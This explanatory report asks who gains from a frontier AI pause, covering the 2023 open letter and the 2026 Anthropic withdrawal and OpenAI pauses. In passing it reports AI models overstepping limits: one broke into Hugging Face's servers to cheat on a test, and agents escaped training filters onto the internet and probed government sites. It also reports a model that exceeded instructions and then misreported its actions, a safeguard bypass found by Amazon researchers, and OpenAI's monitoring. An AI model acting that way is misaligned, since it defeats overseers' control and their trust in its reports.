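# Who gains ground during a frontier AI pause: today's leading companies, rival states or open models

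## What a pause stops, who could gain from it and what counts as catastrophe

A frontier AI pause is a halt to raising the frontier, which is the capability level of the most advanced AI models in existence, released or not. A company can pause voluntarily, a government can impose a pause on the companies under its law, and several governments can agree on one by treaty. The companies at the frontier when a pause begins are the incumbents. In a slowdown, which its advocates call "pacing", frontier development continues but is deliberately kept below full speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the example of a cap on the computing power that companies use for research while they continue to sell access to their models.

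The idea has supporters inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help "pace" their own work, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). A week earlier the public had learned that an OpenAI model had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. The standard objection is that others will not stop. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company can slow only itself, and that one pausing alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The same holds for countries.

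As of December 2026 two American models lead, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra; they top the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, as Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, notes, and their order depends on the test, with Astra first in Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The best model that anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about three months behind by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

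### Compute, open weights and diffusion

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models run on. The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading and a following country and divides compute into three uses: serving customers (inference), research that produces stronger models, and safety research. All three draw on the same chips, so a rule against one use frees chips for the others. New chips also keep arriving whatever the rule. If enough chips pile up during a pause, developers can use this stockpile, called a compute overhang, to make a fast jump when the pause ends.

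Training sets the millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that make up a model. Most top American companies keep these numbers secret and sell access to the models over the internet. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it, modify it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

Followers also advance through diffusion, which means drawing on the leader's work through published research, copied methods, stolen weights or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described how this works in practice in testimony to a US congressional committee (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented campaigns that collect answers from their models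 through networks of disguised accounts, and Anthropic attributes several to Chinese laboratories. Chan adds that distillation improves a model only up to a point, and that Chinese researchers have produced real innovations of their own.

If followers make much of their progress through diffusion from the leader, a pause by the leader slows them too. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on this effect. It argues that with American companies paused, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Followers that depend little on diffusion would keep catching up during the pause.

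### Four things a pause can stop

People who favour "a pause" often mean different things by it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. Recurring targets for a pause are training, internal use, public release and the supply of chips.

The simplest kind of pause is a stop to training. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could require companies to use all of their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for building new models. The companies would keep their income, but any developer beyond the reach of the rule could keep training and narrow the gap with them. The paused companies could still make a little progress by stockpiling training data for later and making their existing models cheaper to run.

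Internal use matters because developers now use their strongest models to help build the next ones. The same proposals include a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. The public would then get new models before the companies' own research teams could use them. A foreign laboratory that trails by three months and has no such rule would also gain, because it could use its newest model for research immediately. It would then have better AI assistance than the leader, though far fewer chips to run it on. If AI assistance speeds up research only slightly, the rule would barely slow the leader.

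Stopping public release affects developers' sales more than their capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model's release over safety concerns, which Parrack counts among the setbacks that delayed the company by weeks to months. A developer in that position keeps the model but forgoes sales, and rivals with products on the market can win those customers. Would-be distillers can't use the stronger model to train their own. A ban on release alone is therefore not a pause as defined above, because a developer can keep building more capable models without releasing them, and may end up further ahead than public rankings show.

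Restricting chip supply is the slowest way to pause AI development. The US export controls of October 2022 and 2023 restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and Chan credits them with slowing Chinese laboratories in the near term. That slowdown helped the leading American companies, and the controls also helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon, whose domestic customers could no longer freely buy American chips. Nvidia had 90 percent or more of Chinese AI chip sales before 2023, while domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent in 2025. Chan expects the controls to speed up Chinese chip development over the longer run. These are the effects of restricting one country's supply, and a cut that applied to everyone would have different winners.

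### Three groups that could gain

The incumbents, today mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, could gain because a pause fixes the ranking while they lead. A challenger that needed one more large training run to catch up could not carry it out.

States outside the pause could gain by continuing to develop frontier AI. In nearly all of the literature, this means China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones, so an arrangement with one or two Chinese firms would leave many others competing.

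Open-weight and unregulated developers could gain because pause rules usually apply only above a threshold. A typical proposal in the 2023 debate would have banned only models trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers who stay below the threshold, or work in a country that didn't sign the agreement, can keep improving their models, as can anyone who modifies weights already published.

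These groups overlap. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are Chinese companies that develop open-weight models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model at hacking and defending computers, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Chinese models are also a majority of the most popular open models on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. A pause in the United States alone would not restrict these companies, either as foreign developers or as publishers of weights, but a joint American and Chinese pause would. The overlap is incomplete, since Amazon, which makes the leading American open-weight model, Ergo, would be covered by any US law.

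A Chinese open-weight model also benefits users outside China. Chan mentions that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. When such a model improves, its American users improve their products, and a criminal group or a third government that downloaded the same files would benefit too.

### What it means to gain ground

The capability gap is the distance between two developers' models on some scale of ability at a given moment. Analysts often convert this gap into time, and the raw lead is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level.

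Catch-up time is the number of months a follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped, and it can be much longer than the raw lead. Gan divides the follower's speed into its own research and diffusion, and assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and slows down until it moves at the pace of its own research alone. The AI Futures Project accordingly estimates China's catch-up time at about a year, compared with a raw lead of four to eight months.

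A follower can also gain ground without any change in the ranking of models, because its catch-up time can shrink while the capability gap stays the same. If both countries comply with a pause, neither improves its models but both keep installing chips, so a follower that later broke the agreement would advance faster than it could have on the first day. In Gan's worked example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 over two years of full compliance. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate real countries. The catch-up time would shrink with other inputs too, as long as compute keeps growing and more compute means faster research.

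Gaining ground can also mean winning users, revenue and bargaining power. Chan told the committee that American companies are far ahead in direct revenue from their models, but that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise treats model intelligence, adoption and global distribution as separate parts of a lead in its scenarios for competition between the two countries in 2028.

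A pause can push these measures in opposite directions. Under the rule that all compute must serve outside customers, the incumbents would have more capacity to sell than ever, so their sales could rise while their capability lead gradually disappeared. The higher sales could not last indefinitely. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes how investors already worry that open models which stay close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost will destroy the leading companies' profit margins. With the frontier standing still, those models would eventually match it.

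A country whose models trail can still ask for concessions if a treaty needs its signature. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any pacing agreement that would keep it permanently in second place.

### A pause by one country and a pause by two

Many arguments over who would gain from a pause mistakenly treat a proposal for a mutual pause as a unilateral one. Alexander later satirized this mistake in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A character called Supporter proposes that the United States negotiate with China over a pause that both would observe and both could verify. Opponent replies that America cannot pause alone because China would race ahead. Supporter explains again that the pause would be mutual, and gets the same answer.

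Supporter then guesses at what the real disagreement might be. China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. A pause could also throw away the benefits of AI, or force people to give up the chatbots they have. Supporter answers each objection, replying to the last that a pause would stop the training of new models but leave existing ones running. Opponent addresses none of these points and keeps attacking a pause that nobody in the conversation has proposed.

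Alexander wrote both parts, so the dialogue isn't evidence of how many critics reason like Opponent. But it is right that the two proposals have different winners. If only one country halts, its rival gains on a fixed target, and the question is how long it takes to catch up. If both halt, the gap between them holds for as long as both comply, and the worry becomes a secret advance, meaning hidden development by a party that has agreed to stop. Countries and developers that never joined could also gain in that case.

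Supporter also says that almost nobody wants a one-country pause, citing the campaign group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, who all ask for an international one. That is less true now that the AI Futures Project, which would prefer an agreement with China, has proposed that the United States start alone if necessary. Under its proposal, the simplest first step would be a temporary pause, and the United States would speed up again if China came close to dominance. Opponent's question is a fair one to ask about that plan.

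### Two definitions of catastrophe

Whether a shift between these groups is good or bad depends on what a person is trying to avoid. One definition of AI catastrophe is human extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), focuses mainly on this outcome and argues that the current course of AI development is unacceptably likely to lead to it.

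The concentration-focused definition is wider because it includes cases in which humanity survives but a small group, company or state gains lasting control over everyone else. Rose Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a handful of people with vast and unchecked power. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the chance of getting one's way despite resistance. The word "lasting" matters because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, concentration alone is not yet a catastrophe, and anyone who predicts one has to explain why the usual means of correction, such as courts or elections, would fail.

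Many published risk figures fit neither definition exactly. The AI Futures Project estimates the chance of an irreversible takeover by AI systems, and Gan's model covers any catastrophic failure or loss of control. Either event could lead to extinction, but people might also survive without control over their future.

If a pause leaves Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone at the frontier for several years, someone who fears extinction may welcome it, because three companies are easier to inspect than thirty and the time can go into safety research. It hardly matters to them which three companies these are. Someone who fears concentrated power will see the law protecting a privileged position. These reactions tend to reverse if open-weight developers catch up instead. No single company can then dictate terms to everyone else, which eases the worry about concentrated power. But someone who fears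 extinction will see many more people holding a capability that no one can withdraw, and a later decision to stop becomes much harder to enforce. Views on a pause also depend on what people expect to happen without one. Hadshar's route to concentrated power includes an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that one developer leaves all the others behind. A person who expects that could support a pause as protection against concentration, even if it shelters the incumbents while it lasts.

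## The six-month pause proposed in March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the best-known call for a pause, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. By early May, 27,565 people had signed the letter.

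### Whom the letter would have bound

The proposed pause applied only to training. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and most AI research could continue. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said it was addressing "a very small pool of actors". It admitted that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed meaning and suggested a limit on the computation used in a training run. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted at most four places in the world that could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 within the six months.

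The proposal therefore capped AI systems at the level OpenAI had already reached. Nearly all Chinese laboratories and every open-weight developer were still below that level, so they could gain ground while complying fully with the letter.

Some signatories had an interest in the result. Elon Musk signed, and launched xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, that July. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, which publishes open-weight models, also signed. Other prominent signatories included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign.

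### The objection that it would help China

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review in April 2023 that he opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China". Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, reports that Schmidt also thought the dangers might be worse than people were saying, and wanted the industry to agree on its own safeguards. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reports that the technology investor Daniel Petre made the same objection, arguing that the Chinese and the Russians would not stop even if the big American companies somehow did.

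The letter asked Chinese laboratories to stop too, but it offered no way to make them. Its organisers answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Geoffrey Miller, who signed, wrote in the comments on *FLI open letter* (2023) that the American industry was probably years ahead of any other. Chinese products of the time gave this some support. Baidu, the Chinese search company, launched its chatbot Ernie Bot that March, and disappointed investors took $3 billion off the company's market value.

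A more general reply to the China argument already existed. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, published three months before the letter, questions whether AI development is an arms race at all. In an arms race each side does better by building, whatever the other side does. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, changes the game by adding a chance that building destroys everyone. Building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, unless disaster strikes, in which case both players lose ten. With a 50 percent chance of disaster if anybody builds, a player can expect these results:

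| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 | −6 |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |

The best choice is now to copy the rival. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start.

With Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, never build if it is above 90 percent, and otherwise do whatever the rival does. Her payoffs treat losing to a rival as no better than extinction. If extinction counts as ten times worse, the lower threshold falls to about 8 percent, so it makes sense for both players to hold back at much smaller risks. The upper threshold stays at 90 percent, because a player who holds back alone could still suffer a disaster caused by the rival. The game is therefore a much better argument for a mutual pause than for pausing while China continues.

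In Grace's second model, one side does benefit from restraint. Each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one player's safety work also protects the other. In one worked case, an unsafe system has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the rival is putting everything into speed. The other player's best move is still to put everything into safety and lose the race, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely. Grace calls the models flawed and claims only that it isn't obvious whether going faster helps. The result depends on the rival using the safety work, which Schmidt had no reason to assume.

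### The objection that it would let rivals reach OpenAI

The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the letter mainly targeted OpenAI and would give other companies, many of which employed signatories, time to catch up. Scott Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI working on AI safety, also presumed in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that the company was the main target. He reported that some colleagues had forcefully advocated slowing down.

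Mowshowitz thought the fear of losing a lead was misplaced. During the pause, OpenAI could have kept collecting data, refining GPT-4 and connecting it to other software, and could have moved the computing power reserved for its next model to GPT-4. After the pause, it would have trained the next model with almost six months' worth of improvements in its methods. He also thought a lead was not worth much if such a short delay could destroy it.

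Mowshowitz accepted that a long pause enforced by governments would "lock in current winners". Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist, also objected to government enforcement, calling it anti-competitive. These complaints seem to conflict with Spinellis's, but they are compatible because the ceiling would have let companies below GPT-4 catch up with OpenAI but not overtake it.

### The objection that work would move to less careful developers

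In September 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a written debate on pausing AI. One contribution, *AI pause will likely backfire* (Nora Belrose, 2023), assumed that any real pause would cover only some Western countries. Belrose predicted that some of the work would move to illegal laboratories inside those countries, which would rent chips abroad to avoid detection. The researchers who cared least about safety would join companies based elsewhere, perhaps without leaving home, and governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead while they could. Legal laboratories would exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by building models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently.

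If this is right, a pause would benefit the least careful developers and raise the risk it was meant to lower. The prediction about loopholes is the most convincing, because developers could still improve their methods under a limit on training computation. The others depend on how long the pause lasts. Few researchers would change countries over a six-month interruption, and few governments could build a national programme in that time. Belrose also warned of a compute overhang, but at the rate of hardware improvement given in the essay, chips would offer only about 15 percent more performance per dollar after six months.

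Grace notes that countries with very different cultures have held back from human cloning and some other valuable technologies without a treaty, because scientists and governments in each reached similar views about the danger. This precedent is encouraging but weak, since AI offers larger and faster rewards than cloning.

### Simple, surgical and regulatory pauses

In an Astral Codex Ten post reviewing the debate, Scott Alexander sorted the proposals by when a pause would start and what would end it. The letter requested a simple pause, which would begin immediately and last for a fixed period. The debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend this option, though many participants had signed the letter. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway, in which case the pause would stop nothing. If it did stop something,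 whoever ignored it would gain, and Alexander expected the companies that cared most about safety to be the most likely to obey.

A surgical pause starts just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have better models to study. Its length depends on how far ahead the leader is. If the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years away, Alexander says, the West should pause for very slightly less than two years. China would gain almost two years of ground, but the West would still finish first, having used nearly all of its lead for safety. A single leading company could do this without anyone else's agreement.

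Nobody knows exactly how long the lead is or when the danger begins, and a leader that overestimates its lead loses first place to the follower. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, warned that the United States might also see China closing in and end the pause early. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, later argued for waiting to pause in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Shulman said that a few extra months matter far more once AI can speed up its own development, and that an early voluntary pause may use up the willingness to stop at that point.

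A regulatory pause ends when a government has an agency able to judge new models. David Manheim proposed one modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which would quickly approve small models and examine frontier ones for dangerous abilities. Countries that refused to cooperate or to set up their own regulators would face measures such as limits on chip exports. Small developers would benefit from quick approval at first, but the later effect depends on how strict the agency becomes. Alexander compares it to the US nuclear regulator, which was created in 1975. No nuclear plant ordered after that opened until 2023. An AI agency that strict would leave the incumbents with the strongest approved models and nobody licensed to surpass them. Quintin Pope, who regarded centralised power as the biggest threat from AI, opposed rules that would concentrate power in a few supposedly safer companies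 and preferred rules that help small laboratories catch up.

### What developers released from April to September 2023

No company paused. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had predicted as much in April, as Capelouto (2023), in *Microsoft president*, reports. Six months after the letter its organiser, the physicist Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected them to stop. The main releases of those months were:

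| Developers | Releases |
|---|---|
| Leading American companies | Google's PaLM 2 (May); Anthropic's Claude 2 (July); image and voice features for OpenAI's ChatGPT (September) |
| Chinese companies | Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen (April); iFlytek's Spark (May); Baidu's Ernie Bot opened to the general public (August) |
| Open-weight developers | Falcon 40B from Abu Dhabi (May); Meta's Llama 2 (July); Alibaba's Qwen-7B (August); Falcon 180B and the French company Mistral's first model (September) |

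None of these models was stronger overall than GPT-4, so the ceiling would have allowed all of them, including Alibaba's first open-weight Qwen model and Llama 2, which gave developers everywhere a capable model to build on. Much of the progress that critics feared a pause would hand to Chinese and open-weight developers was therefore outside the letter's proposed limits.

The clearest conflict with the letter came from Google, a challenger to OpenAI. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and reported in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A pause that everyone obeyed would probably have set Google back more than OpenAI, the opposite of what Spinellis predicted.

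OpenAI's choice also makes the period a rough test of the Future of Life Institute's claim that six months is too short to catch up. The best public model barely improved from March to September, and no Chinese or open-weight developer matched it. But American companies kept doing research and buying chips, so no Chinese leader had an American halt to exploit, and the US export controls of October 2022 were already limiting China's chip supply. The releases therefore cannot settle whether Schmidt was right about a real pause, and they provide no evidence on whether researchers would have moved abroad, as Belrose expected.

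After Google's Gemini, the next clear rival to GPT-4 was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. If governments had capped AI systems at GPT-4's level for a year and its competitors had kept up the same pace, Google and Anthropic would have been the first to catch up with OpenAI.

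## What happened when Anthropic and OpenAI were stopped in 2026

No frontier company paused in 2023, so every claim about who would gain was a prediction. In 2026, two leading companies stopped part of their work while their competitors carried on. The US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models from 12 June to 1 July. OpenAI interrupted its own training in the summer and again in late September, when it also shelved a new model. Only OpenAI's training stops were pauses in the strict sense, because Anthropic could keep building stronger models throughout. These stops were short, but they offer some evidence of what a company loses by stopping alone.

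### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations, to help them defend computer systems.

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export", so the order covered a German engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Berlin.

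Americans could still legally use both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown that night. A company that knew its customers' nationalities could have kept serving the Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they now need such checks.

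The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

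Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. But if its tests are right, a hacker who wanted this ability could have got it from a competitor on the day of the order. In that case, removing Anthropic's product did little for security, though it gave its rivals a clear commercial opening.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that exports of the models, including deemed exports, no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

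It returned with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of compute. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

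### Where Anthropic's customers could go

The easiest substitute for Fable 5 was another Anthropic model. The order let Anthropic keep selling all its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and the company lost little when customers switched to them. Other customers could move to GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7.

There are no public data on how many customers did either. Even weekly usage figures would be hard to interpret, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time to establish a normal level of use. The terms also changed when it returned. Most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and needed separate usage credits after that. A low number of users in July could therefore be due to the price rather than to customers leaving for OpenAI.

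Some competitors lost sales as well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude models through their cloud services and had to wait for Fable 5 to return. Amazon and Google also develop their own models, so the withdrawal removed a competitor to those models but also a product they sold.

If a single narrow bypass is enough to take a model off the market, every developer has a worrying incentive to hunt for bypasses in its competitors' models. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. One of the four criteria is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models. The Amazon finding would score low on that criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

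Customers outside the United States had the strongest reason to switch permanently, because they learned that the US government could cut them off from an American model within hours over a concern it had not explained in detail. Some probably moved to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, but there is no count of how many did.

The withdrawal may also have slowed followers slightly, because for 19 days nobody could distil Fable 5 through a customer account. They could still distil GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models.

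The order threatened Anthropic's research much less than its sales, because it did not stop training and American employees could still lawfully work with the two models. The restriction on foreign employees could have slowed research that relied on those models, but Anthropic has not published how many people it affected or how much work they lost.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's advantage in the market did not last long. At the government's request, it initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The system is officially voluntary, but as the title suggests, Lawfare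 regards the order and the request together as licensing in practice.

A legal order forced Anthropic to withdraw a product that customers were already using, while OpenAI agreed to hold back one that most customers had never had. Holding back a product is less disruptive and loses fewer existing users. It is unknown how much OpenAI lost by limiting GPT-5.6's release.

If officials restrain each new frontier model in turn, each incumbent loses a few weeks of sales, so none gains much on the others. Developers whose models fall below the level that attracts official attention are more likely to gain, as are foreign developers that never submit their models. Critics of licensing expect incumbents to gain over a longer period, because they can best afford the process. The evidence so far covers only nineteen days and one limited release, which is too little to show which prediction is right.

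### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's interruptions began in July, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers in any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let individual projects restart as it made them safer.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had gone further, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The post gives no exact dates for the pause. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold, as was a significant share of the work on Astra, its next line of models. Early evidence suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and on 1 September OpenAI confirmed in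 *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first of its models to reach the company's "Critical" level.

A model first learns to predict text, in pretraining, and later practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, in reinforcement learning. Many of the recent gains in ability come from the later stage. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports figures that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published in December for two older OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A company that stops reinforcement learning therefore gives up a lot, even if it continues pretraining.

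Some of the burden outlasted the two weeks. OpenAI now checks its models for signs of break-ins, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, and estimates that the checks use about 20 percent as much compute as the work they cover. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The company spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure in dollars or months.

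Its closest competitor, Anthropic, did not follow, saying it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Opponents of one-sided pauses describe this situation, in which one company stops and a rival of similar strength continues.

### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the company's filters, reached the real internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. According to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

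OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October (11 days). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company decided to halt on Friday 25 September, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If so, the pause probably lasted about six days for most of the company's work.

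This pause was broader than the summer one while it lasted. OpenAI stopped evaluation and tool use, so it also gave up much of the help its best models could give its own researchers. No government required OpenAI or anyone else to do this. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont,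 *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI sales and publicity, while the training pause cost it progress on future models.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning; its largest run stays on hold | Says that week that it does not need to slow down |
| 20 September | Stops a training run after an agent reaches the internet | |
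| 25 September | Halts training of its most capable models | |
| 28 September | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 1 October | Ends the pause | |
| 9 November | | Releases Fable 5.2 |
| By 17 November | Has released GPT-6.2 Astra | |
| 30 November | | Discloses a delay to its next model |

On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed frontier reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models, now without internet access during training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers and find remaining gaps. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier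 reinforcement learning run. These measures take staff and compute that could otherwise go into making models more capable.

### Did OpenAI lose its lead?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, is a rough measure of which company was ahead. OpenAI kept the record for more than five weeks after its September pause ended, with GPT-6 Astra at 169 points. It lost the record on 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 174. By 17 November, Epoch AI had found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

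The pauses were too short to account for the size of Anthropic's brief lead. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a company that made no progress during both the two-week pause and the 11-day pause would fall about one point behind. Fable 5.2 beat the old record by five points, which is equivalent to a little over four months of progress.

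The true delay was probably longer than 25 days, because OpenAI's largest run was on hold for an unknown time and the extra security work continued. At the average rate, a three-month delay would account for about 3.5 points, enough to matter between two companies this close. The index cannot show whether it happened, because it compares released models, and a newly released model often beats an older one.

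If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October instead of shelving it, the company might have raised its own record before Anthropic's release. But GPT-6.1 would probably not have scored higher than its successor, GPT-6.2, which only matched Fable 5.2. In that case, Anthropic would still have drawn level or gone ahead on 9 November, unless releasing GPT-6.1 had also let OpenAI release GPT-6.2 sooner. Customers waited at most about seven weeks for a new Astra model.

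The scores are even weaker evidence of how the June withdrawal affected Anthropic. The company went without its best product for 19 days and still reached the top of the index five months later, in November, as one would expect from a stop on release. But with the revenue and staff time it lost, Anthropic might have released a stronger model, or the same one sooner.

### The missing evidence on switching

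In OpenAI's 30 November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted by The Rupture Brief. They may well be right, but the essay also proposes safety standards for the whole industry, and a company that wants rivals to accept limits has a reason to publicize its own sacrifice. The quoted passage gives no figures for lost customers or months of delay.

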